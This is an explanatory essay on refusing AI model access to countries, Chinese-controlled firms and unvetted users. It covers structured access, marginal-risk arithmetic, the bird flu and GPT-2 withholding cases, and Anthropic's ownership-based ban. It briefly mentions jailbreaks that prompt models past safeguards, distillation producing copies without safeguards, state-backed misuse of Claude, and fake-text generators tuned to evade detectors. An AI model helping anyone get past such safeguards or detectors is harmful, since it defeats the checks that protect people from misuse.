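# Refusing AI Models to Governments, Adversaries and Unvetted Users on Safety Grounds

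## What a refusal is and when it would prevent harm

A refusal of access is a decision not to supply an AI model, or some of its capabilities, to a given party. That party may be everyone in a country, a company, a government department, or any person whose identity the developer has not checked. Most recent refusals concern large general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, which write text and software and can also find weaknesses in computer systems. Both companies are American and sell their models over the internet. They often say they turn customers away to prevent harm, but sometimes a government makes the decision for them.

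A refusal here means denying someone access to a model, or giving them a weaker version than other customers get. The term does not cover a model that declines a single request. A customer who asks for help with a nerve agent and gets no answer can still ask the model about tax law.

### Five grounds for refusing

Developers and governments refuse access on at least five grounds, and each ground obliges them to find out something different about the customer.

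Location is the simplest ground for refusal. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports access to its models, and treats all others as unsupported. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company may block or suspend the account of anyone who uses its services from an unsupported region or offers them to others there. Customers who signed up in a supported country may also have trouble logging in while travelling.

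Some refusals depend on who owns or controls a company, because a company can avoid a location-based rule by incorporating elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's existing ban to organisations controlled by owners in an unsupported region, wherever those organisations operate. The ban covers any firm that companies headquartered in such a region own by more than 50%, directly or indirectly. A Singapore business with a majority owner headquartered in Shanghai would be covered.

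A refusal based on nationality applies to people wherever they are. On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said it had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation.

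Under a fourth kind of rule, the developer refuses anyone it has not vetted, so applicants have to make a case for access. Vetting means checking who a user is, who controls them and what they intend. OpenAI applies this rule in Daybreak, its programme for people who do cybersecurity work. Ordinary customers can use the company's general models with their standard safeguards, but only organisations approved for the programme's upper tier can use its specialised cyber models, and they may not resell or share that access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as moving away from restricting what its models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

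Finally, a developer can keep a customer but refuse it particular uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that Anthropic, the company he heads, would not supply Claude to the US defence department for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department could keep using Claude for everything else in its contracts. Such limits are common in published policies. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the published rules of 30 developers and found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI all prohibited surveillance to some extent. He adds that a firm in a restricted industry may be able to negotiate a looser private contract, which regulators and the public would not see.

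Safety depends on what someone would do with the model, and these rules differ in how closely they track that. A developer can easily check where a customer is, but a rule based on location or nationality shuts out many people who would have done nothing wrong. A rule based on intended use is the most closely tied to harm, but before granting access, a developer knows little about a customer's intentions beyond what the customer chooses to tell it.

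### Hosted services and structured access

A refusal only works if the developer keeps control of the model. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer can keep that file on its own servers and let customers send questions to the model (a hosted service), or it can publish the file (an open-weight model). Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission.

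Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, named the first arrangement and set out its theory. Under structured access, a developer controls how users interact with a model so that they can use it without learning enough to make their own version. Shevlane divides the controls into two kinds. *Use controls* govern who may do what with the model. Some are built into the software, as when a developer trains a model to avoid certain outputs. Others are procedural. For example, a developer that wants no one to use its model for medical diagnosis can leave medical material in the training data and reject applicants who plan to use the model that way. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from retraining the safeguards away or building a copy without them, and use controls are worth little without this protection.

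Shevlane also explains that a developer cannot get the same result by publishing part of a model, because no amount of disclosure limits people to good uses. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT but, worried about offensive output, held back the code that produces the text. Users then had either a chatbot that produced no text or, if they found replacement code online, the complete system.

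A host has many more options. It can make users log in, and it can sort uses into classes. For its GPT-3 models, OpenAI generally accepted keyword extraction, forbade spam, and judged social media posts case by case. A host can also set quotas, which also hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on the first model's answers. It can monitor what users ask, cut off those who break the rules, and withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) illustrates how far these powers go. The company was keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days so that it could study jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model past its safeguards. The government's order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and Anthropic announced the same day that it was removing the models for everyone.

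Publishing a model's weights rules out refusal almost entirely, because the developer cannot take back copies that people already have and by default does not see how they use them. These are two of the five properties that *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists as distinguishing open models. The developer can still restrict use through the licence, but a hostile user can ignore it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation that Chinese users put Meta's open-weight models to military purposes that the licence expressly prohibited. Klyman notes that hardly anyone is paid to enforce such terms, though he thinks they still deter the large majority of users who mean no harm.

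The host's control also has limits. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a release is safe just because it is closed, since users get past the safeguards of hosted models as well. Harmful requests are also hard to identify through monitoring, because a request to find the flaws in a piece of software looks much the same whether the person asking wants to repair them or exploit them.

Another objection concerns power, because structured access lets a company with its own commercial interests decide who may use an important technology. Shevlane first answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He then questions whether open release spreads power, since people who download a model can use it but gain no say over how others use it, and those who already have money, data and legal authority may profit most. He also suggests that structured access could keep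 AI from governments that want it for political repression. His first answer depends on institutions that hardly existed when he wrote. Two years later, Kembery and Reed (2024) found in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that companies still often made these decisions ad hoc, without openness and with little evidence.

### Marginal risk

Whether a refusal prevents harm depends on what the refused person does next. If another tool would serve them equally well, the refusal only delays them by a few minutes.

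The quantity at stake is marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. The idea entered the AI debate as a way to judge open-weight releases. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a policy brief that asked practitioners to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology. Kapoor and colleagues later turned the brief's suggestion into a method. In their standard example, an open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but if the same information is on Wikipedia, the model duplicates a risk that already existed.

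The method has six steps. The analyst first names the threat and the people behind it, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently. The second and third steps are to describe the risk that exists without open models and the defences that society already has against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model increases that risk, judges how easily new defences could deal with the increase, and sets out the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They note that this does not make the six studies wrong, but none of them alone established an increase in risk.

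The answer also varies widely by type of harm. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. That judgement was about the models of early 2024 and needs redoing as models improve. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found the marginal risk considerable, because people with no special skill could use an open image model that someone had tuned to depict a specific person, and many such models ran on a phone.

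Developers have since applied the idea to their own releases. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, compared it with models already available, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI gave the comparison more importance than in earlier releases because it could do so little once the weights were public. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing alternatives.

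The same comparison works for a refusal, with the best substitute that the refused party can get as the baseline. But Kapoor and colleagues state that their method cannot settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or account for the downsides of holding a model back. Anyone deciding whether to refuse access to a model has to do both.

### The argument as arithmetic

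The case for refusing a group on grounds of harm rests on four premises:

1. The group contains people who would do serious harm.
2. The model would help those people more than the best substitute would.
3. The refusal keeps enough of them out.
4. The harm avoided exceeds the benefits lost.

The first is easy to grant for any large group, and for that reason it proves little. It can also take an indirect form. Anthropic did not claim that the staff of Chinese-owned firms mean harm. Its argument was that the law in China can compel those firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the individuals would prefer. The second and third premises carry most of the weight, and a simple formula shows how they interact:

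Harm prevented = (1 − e) × n × (h1 − h2)

Here n is the number of harmful projects that members of the group would attempt, and e is the share of those projects that evade the refusal, for instance through a false identity or a middleman. The expected harm of each project is h1 with the model and h2 with the best substitute. Without a refusal, the total harm is n × h1. With a refusal, each project that evades it still causes h1, and each of the others causes h2. Subtracting the total harm with a refusal from the total without one gives the formula. If someone abandons a project because they can't use the model, h2 is 0 for that project.

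The loss on the other side has the same form:

Benefit lost = (1 − f) × m × (g1 − g2)

There are m legitimate uses, and a share f of them gets access despite the refusal. Each use yields a benefit of g1 with the model and g2 without it. Both formulas have to use the same unit, which assumes that somebody can weigh the harm from a hacked hospital network against the benefit of hours saved in an office.

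This example uses invented numbers. If n = 100, e = 0.4, h1 = 10 and h2 = 7, the refusal prevents 0.6 × 100 × 3 = 180 units of harm. If m = 10,000, f = 0.1 and g1 − g2 = 0.01, each legitimate user loses very little, and the total loss is 0.9 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 90 units. The refusal therefore does more good than harm. If a better substitute then appears and h2 rises to 9.5, the harm prevented falls to 30 units. The loss stays at 90 if the new substitute is no better for legitimate users, so the same refusal now does net harm. The table adds two variations, also with invented numbers.

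| Case | Harm prevented | Benefit lost | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting numbers | 180 | 90 | +90 |
| Better substitute (h2 = 9.5) | 30 | 90 | −60 |
| Better substitute, no evasion at all (e = 0) | 50 | 90 | −40 |
| Better substitute, vetting readmits most legitimate users (f = 0.8) | 30 | 20 | +10 |

With the starting numbers, the refusal breaks even when h2 reaches 8.5, or when evasion reaches 70%. The third row is perhaps the most useful for policy. Once the substitute is nearly as good, even perfect enforcement can't make the refusal worthwhile, because there is too little harm left to prevent. Letting harmless users back in can make it worthwhile, which is why vetting is more attractive than a blanket ban. The gain shrinks if some dangerous applicants also pass the vetting. In the last row, a rise in e from 0.4 to 0.6 would eliminate it.

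Because the formula uses averages, it can overstate how much harm a refusal prevents. Suppose the model adds 21 units of harm to each of 10 projects run by well-funded groups and 1 unit to each of the other 90. The average is still 3. But if the well-funded groups are also the best at evasion, and all 10 of their projects are among the 40 that get through, the refusal stops 60 projects to which the model would have added 1 unit each. It therefore prevents 60 units of harm, rather than the 180 calculated with the formula.

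The difference h1 − h2 can even be negative. The host of a model watches for misuse. Amodei says that Anthropic shut down cyberattacks, backed by the Chinese Communist Party, that tried to abuse Claude. No host watches an attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, so a refusal that drives him to one may increase the harm, even if the substitute is somewhat weaker.

Effects that take years need a term of their own, L, which gives:

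Net effect = harm prevented − benefit lost + L

L can be positive or negative. Refused states may build their own models, and the refusing side then loses them as customers and can no longer see what they do. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that the absence of OpenAI's products from China spurred the growth of domestic models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. The news story does not estimate how much of that growth would have happened anyway. Anthropic expects the opposite effect, because the firms it refuses could otherwise use its models to speed up their own AI development, including through distillation. Kembery and Reed add that if a restriction shuts out safety researchers, their work comes later and future systems carry more risk.

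### Which quantities are hardest to observe

Legitimate use is the easiest part to estimate, at least when a developer cuts off existing customers. Amodei says that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars of revenue when it cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, it roughly indicates what access was worth to the firms that paid for it, but it leaves out everyone who would have benefited from their work.

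Evasion is much harder to measure, because a successful evader looks like an ordinary customer. A developer can count the accounts it has closed, but that number rises both when evasion grows and when detection improves. Outsiders know even less, since three of the ten leading developers in a 2023 survey that Klyman describes disclosed how they enforced their rules on use. The number of harmful projects, n, depends on the intentions of people who have good reason to hide them, and Kembery and Reed expect modelling such actors to be a significant challenge. L probably can't be measured, because nobody can observe the same decade without the refusal.

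The hardest part to measure is h1 − h2. A proper test would give similar people the same dangerous task, some with the model and some with the best substitute, but for the gravest harms no one can let the experiment run to its end. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones. The parties also have a stake in the answer. When the US government ordered Anthropic to shut out foreign nationals, Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale, replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what had alarmed the officials. That amounts to claiming that h1 and h2 were nearly equal.

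Small errors in the estimates change the result a lot, because the formula subtracts one large uncertain number from another. In the example with h2 at 9.5, the refusal prevents almost nothing if that estimate is 5% too low, and nearly twice the calculated 30 units if it is 5% too high.

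## Withheld results: the bird flu papers and GPT-2

Before the current wave of refusals, there were two disputes over withholding results that researchers would normally have published. In 2011 a US government board asked two journals to remove the methods from papers on bird flu. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text-writing model. The papers and the models were all published in full within about a year, which raises the question of what the delays achieved.

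### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) each found mutations that let H5N1, a strain of bird flu, pass through the air between ferrets. If the mutations worked the same way in people, the virus might cause a pandemic. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*.

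That autumn the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises it on research open to misuse, to review both papers. In 2005 the board had recommended open publication of work that reconstructed the 1918 flu virus. This time, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), it took the unprecedented step of recommending that the journals publish the conclusions without the data that would let someone repeat the experiments or make the viruses another way. NIH (2011) announced in December that the government had passed this advice on to the authors and editors, and described the advice as non-binding.

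By then, the result was already known to exist. Fouchier had described his work at a conference in September and then to journalists, according to a statement by *Science*'s editor carried by Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The board could still hope to withhold the method and the specific mutations.

The journals agreed to consider shortened papers only if flu researchers and surveillance laboratories around the world could get the full details, so the government began designing a system to give those details to people with suitable credentials and affiliations. In March 2012, officials told NSABB, when it asked, that they had not yet found a workable mechanism. Part of the difficulty was probably that the people who needed the mutations worked in many countries, so somebody would have had to decide which foreign institutions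 to trust and then stop every recipient from passing the details on. NSABB's report left the design of such a system, and whether it was desirable at all, to later discussion among governments, publishers, scientists and the public.

At the same March meeting, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. NSABB (2012) explained that the data did not appear to enable immediate misuse that would endanger the public, and that new evidence suggested knowing the mutations could improve international surveillance. One author had also clarified that the altered virus spread through the air but, like the natural strain, killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe.

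Both papers then came out. *Science* devoted a whole issue to H5N1 and made it free to read, according to the blog emptywheel, which called the board's fears entirely unfounded. The blog made that judgment as soon as the second paper appeared, too early to know whether it was right. The board may also have been right to hesitate over the first drafts, even if the later evidence justified publication.

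The delay gave people time to act. In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers declared a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, which they later extended. By the March meeting, the government had a new policy for overseeing federally funded research with dangerous uses. In November, the board listed four features that might justify restricting the circulation of flu research: a more transmissible or more harmful strain, a risk in the near term, a lack of good countermeasures, and results that people with ordinary expertise could misuse with little further information. But the delay also left surveillance laboratories without a published list of the mutations for months. Nobody has shown that it stopped an attack, and the board wrote that such assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments".

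### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on eight million web pages to predict the next word. GPT-2 could continue an opening sentence for a page or more, and on familiar subjects it produced a reasonable sample about half the time. It also made mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people out of passwords or money). The company therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code. It published a version less than a tenth of that size. OpenAI called this an experiment and was not sure it was the right decision. It acknowledged that other researchers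 could reproduce the model, but expected that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications.

The company then published larger versions in turn, a procedure that it called staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave this timeline:

| 2019 | Largest version published | Released with it |
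| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | Report on misuse and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

Four universities joined as research partners in the meantime. Cornell tested whether people believed the model's text, and a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its text. The standard contract allowed only approved internal research and barred partners from passing the model on. They had to report to OpenAI every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submission. OpenAI could block publication only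 on safety grounds.

Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and each new partner raised the risk of a leak. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them several models on the same terms. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly because researchers who depend on a developer for access may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering.

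The partners' results influenced the release. In Cornell's survey, readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* cites the small increase between the last two as a reason to publish. The Middlebury researchers provided evidence against publishing by retraining GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. Defences had improved, but OpenAI's new detector still caught only about 95% of the full model's output, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* had said that a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

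By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models before, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the computing at about $50,000 and reported scores similar to OpenAI's on most of the standard tests. They had adapted code from Grover, a fake-news generator that researchers in Seattle had built to study the threat. The public therefore went without a model of this size for about six months, rather than the nine that OpenAI's timeline suggests. The delay was much shorter for Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. The company first offered it as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

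OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that they had built anything, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI attributed them to press coverage of its announcement, so the warning seems to have attracted some of the interest. In November the company reported no strong evidence of misuse but said it could not know of every threat. Solaiman and colleagues noted that sophisticated criminals and states were hard to observe and that several governments had experimented with such models.

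This record does not show that the delay prevented misuse. GPT-2 may have been a poor tool for misuse, since Solaiman and colleagues found that it needed considerable human supervision to produce convincing messages reliably. Skilled groups may also have misused it unnoticed. A better test would compare misuse before and after November 2019, when OpenAI released the full model to the public. If misuse stayed rare, the delay probably prevented little.

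GPT-2 is now mainly of historical interest. By May 2024, anyone could train a copy of its smallest version in 90 minutes on a rented server for $20 (Willison, 2024). Far more capable models are free to download, including OpenAI's own gpt-oss. But this does not settle whether OpenAI's caution was sensible in 2019, when nobody had seen the effects of releasing such a model. Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement, has since had doubts about the general approach. Willison (2024) quotes him warning against using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

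### The case for open publication

Most academic language researchers disliked OpenAI's decision at the time. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the common complaint that the company's only reason for withholding the model was publicity. Among the exceptions was The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which defended the choice, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

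VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* raised the objection that other researchers could not fully verify or replicate the results. People who cannot examine a model also have to take the developer's word that it is too dangerous to give them. EFF, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

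Supporters of openness also argue that publication speeds up defence. The Grover team published its fake-news generator for that reason, after finding that the largest version could recognise text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. OpenAI's later results weaken the argument somewhat. Its best detector used a model that does not generate text, and it mainly needed a large supply of GPT-2's output. OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each version in May while still withholding the two largest models. The flu researchers had no such option, because the mutations surveillance laboratories wanted to look for were the same ones an attacker would want to copy.

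Restricting results to legitimate scientists also requires deciding who counts as one. *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011) quoted the virologist Vincent Racaniello, who argued that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who bring a fresh view to a problem. A test of credentials would tend to exclude such scientists, and might well have excluded the two Brown students, whose inexperience was part of what made their replication informative. Formal licences would have a similar drawback. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Congressional Research Service, 2013) listed federal licensing of flu researchers among Congress's options and warned that such measures might reduce both the number and the quality of studies.

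US policy has leaned towards openness since the Cold War. In September 1985 the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military use, but a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study had concluded that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss.

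The directive covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. These results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If an agency sees a security risk, it must classify the research, and it is supposed to decide this before awarding the grant. It may not restrict unclassified research or its publication unless a statute allows it. Universities still rely on this policy. Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021) explains that the policy is meant to keep fundamental research free of the deemed export rules, which treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country.

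NSDD-189 leaves little room for letting some scientists read an unclassified result while barring others, which probably helps explain why the government could only make a request to the flu journals. The directive did not apply to GPT-2, which a private organisation had developed with its own money. It separates fundamental research from proprietary research, and the commercial models that companies now refuse to some customers are proprietary.

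### When publication helps attackers more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined the claim that openness makes people safer. They asked what determines whether publishing a dangerous result does more to help some people misuse it or to help others guard against misuse.

How much publication helps attackers depends largely on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It helps incompetent attackers very little, and the most capable can make the discovery themselves. Attackers in between gain most, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Where this zone lies depends on what the researcher publishes. A new idea mainly helps strong teams, while finished weights help people who could not afford to train the model. OpenAI similarly expected the staged release of GPT-2 to affect mostly attackers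 of low or middling ability, though it thought that highly skilled groups, such as those working for states, were the most likely to have the means and motive to misuse the model.

Publication helps defenders only if a defence exists and they can put it in place at a bearable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI researchers have borrowed too much from computer security on this question. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Critics of the release borrowed from the same field. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

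Openness about software flaws works well because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

Misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change than software. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software update can remove. Shevlane and Dafoe compare this with a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the locking system in each building. In the most extreme cases, the knowledge helps attackers but hardly helps defenders. For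 example, the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe see two problems with the usual reply, that fakes can be detected. Attackers can train their systems to get past a detector. When the Grover team filtered the model's articles through its own detector, the ones that got through were harder to recognise. Detectors may also be impractical, since catching faked voices could mean monitoring telephone calls and flagging many genuine ones. The defenders are also sometimes large companies, such as Facebook, that could have made the discovery without help.

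They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security on balance in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. They argue from examples and do not measure that share. They also leave out the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so publishing a result could reduce security on balance and still be worthwhile.

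Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude one common argument from the usual marginal-risk reasoning, that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. They would ask instead what rule the whole field should follow. Otherwise every laboratory can justify publishing by pointing to another, and dangerous results come out without anyone taking responsibility. But a laboratory cannot impose its rule on the others. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his own replication of GPT-2 and changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The Brown students published theirs anyway, and after that Leahy and OpenAI could keep very little from anyone by withholding their models.

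## Bans on companies controlled from China

OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to sell their models to customers in China, and Anthropic also refuses companies elsewhere if owners in China control them. Their current models are far harder to reproduce than GPT-2, which OpenAI could not keep scarce because other people were able to build it. But such a ban works only if the developer can tell who is using its model. Anthropic's reports describe large groups of users in China who sent Claude millions of requests before the company stopped them.

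### From location to ownership

OpenAI did not support access from mainland China, but developers there still used its models through its API, which lets a company's software send requests to a model directly. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block API traffic from unsupported regions starting on 9 July. The block depended on where a request came from, not on who owned the company that sent it.

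The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports, citing the Financial Times, that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore are used to avoid such controls and acquire American technology. Anthropic responded in September 2025 with a ban based on majority ownership. According to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, said that no major US AI company had previously imposed a formal, public ban of this kind.

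Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy has been in force since 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic refuses anyone located in an unsupported region, any entity headquartered or incorporated there, and any entity controlled or majority-owned by people or organisations there. The policy also covers customers who buy Claude through a cloud platform or a reseller, according to Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require business customers and their users to comply with it.

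The table applies the tests to five invented customers.

| Customer | Refused? | Deciding test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer at a French company, working from Shanghai | Yes | Location |
| Engineer at a Shanghai company, working from Paris | Yes | Employer's headquarters |
| Singapore company with a 60% owner in Beijing | Yes | Majority ownership |
| German company with a 30% Chinese shareholder that appoints most of the board | Probably | Control |
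| Chinese citizen in London, working for an independent British company | No | None applies |

The last row follows from The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026), a Russian article about the same policy. It explains that a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local company does not lose access because of their citizenship. The US government's order of June 2026, by contrast, excluded foreign nationals wherever they lived.

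Anthropic calls the November text a clarification of its existing policy, and the record mostly supports that. The 2025 announcement already banned organisations whose ownership structure put them under the control of an unsupported region, such as through majority ownership. Al-Manar's *أنثروبيك توضح قيود استخدام Claude في روسيا والصين* relays a Russian technology site's finding that a May 2026 version of the policy had the same provisions. But the 2025 announcement mentioned only companies as majority owners, while the current policy also counts individuals. In 2025, a founder who lived in Shanghai and held most of the shares in a Singapore start-up might have thought the company was exempt, but the current policy clearly bans it.

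Control is also harder to check than location. A minority shareholder can control a company through special voting shares or a private agreement about who sits on the board, and neither needs to appear in a public register. Anthropic probably has to rely heavily on what customers tell it, at least until something in their use of Claude reveals who controls them.

### Harm prevention and rivalry between states

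Anthropic gave several reasons for the 2025 rule, and only some of them concern the prevention of harm.

Anthropic argued that the law can compel Chinese-controlled firms to help the state, but it did not say which law. Western governments usually cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about how far this duty reaches, particularly for subsidiaries abroad.

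Suppose a Chinese-owned logistics company in Singapore uses Claude to plan deliveries. Officials in Beijing could order the parent company to lend them the account, or to hand over software that the subsidiary wrote with Claude's help. But the Chinese state can also open accounts under false names, and Anthropic says a state-backed group has used Claude. The ban therefore prevents only harm for which officials need a real company's account. Such an account might well be more useful to them, because heavy use of it would look normal. Anthropic's announcement cites no case in which officials forced a customer to share its account or software.

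Anthropic also feared that Chinese-owned firms would use Claude to develop products that would end up serving hostile armed forces and intelligence services. This reason is about harm, but it depends on which country those forces serve, since Anthropic was itself supplying Claude to the US defence department.

Distillation raises concerns about both competition and safety. In the 2025 announcement, Anthropic worried that it would help Chinese firms compete with companies in the United States and allied countries. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giants accuse Chinese rivals of mass data theft* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that models copied this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A copy of Claude might then help someone plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon, which Claude would have refused to do.

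Anthropic's remaining reason is openly about rivalry between states. In its announcement, Anthropic said that responsible AI companies should make sure their technology serves the strategic interests of the United States and its allies. It also tied the ban to its support for export controls meant to prevent authoritarian countries from developing the most advanced AI. Asked about the ban, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the case but that China opposed turning technology and trade into political weapons.

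How to judge the ban depends on which of these reasons is its purpose. Slowing down a harmless Chinese software company counts against the ban if the purpose is to prevent harm, but it is part of the aim if the purpose is to keep China behind. A ban could therefore fail to prevent harm and still help keep China behind. Anthropic might reply that the two purposes are connected, since an authoritarian state with the best AI could do great harm. That is a forecast about world politics, and evidence about misuse of Claude can do little to confirm it.

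Anthropic also has a commercial motive. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises what the company told investors about China when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Anthropic warned that failing, or even appearing to fail, to keep foreign state actors away from its technology could bring regulatory action, damage its reputation and lose it business. A ban could therefore pay for itself even if it prevented no harm.

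### The revenue Anthropic gave up and the revenue it kept

CNA reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the 2025 rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". Amodei later gave a roughly consistent figure of several hundred million. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.382 billion. At that rate, a loss of $300 million a year would have been about 5% of its sales. Cook expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest, because American providers already faced barriers in China and many groups there had chosen local models.

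Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its rules provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate appeared in the registration statement that the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). An amended filing of 2 November repeated the estimate and put total revenue for those months at $33.242 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* relays a calculation by the newspaper Vedomosti that puts the violators' share at between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion.

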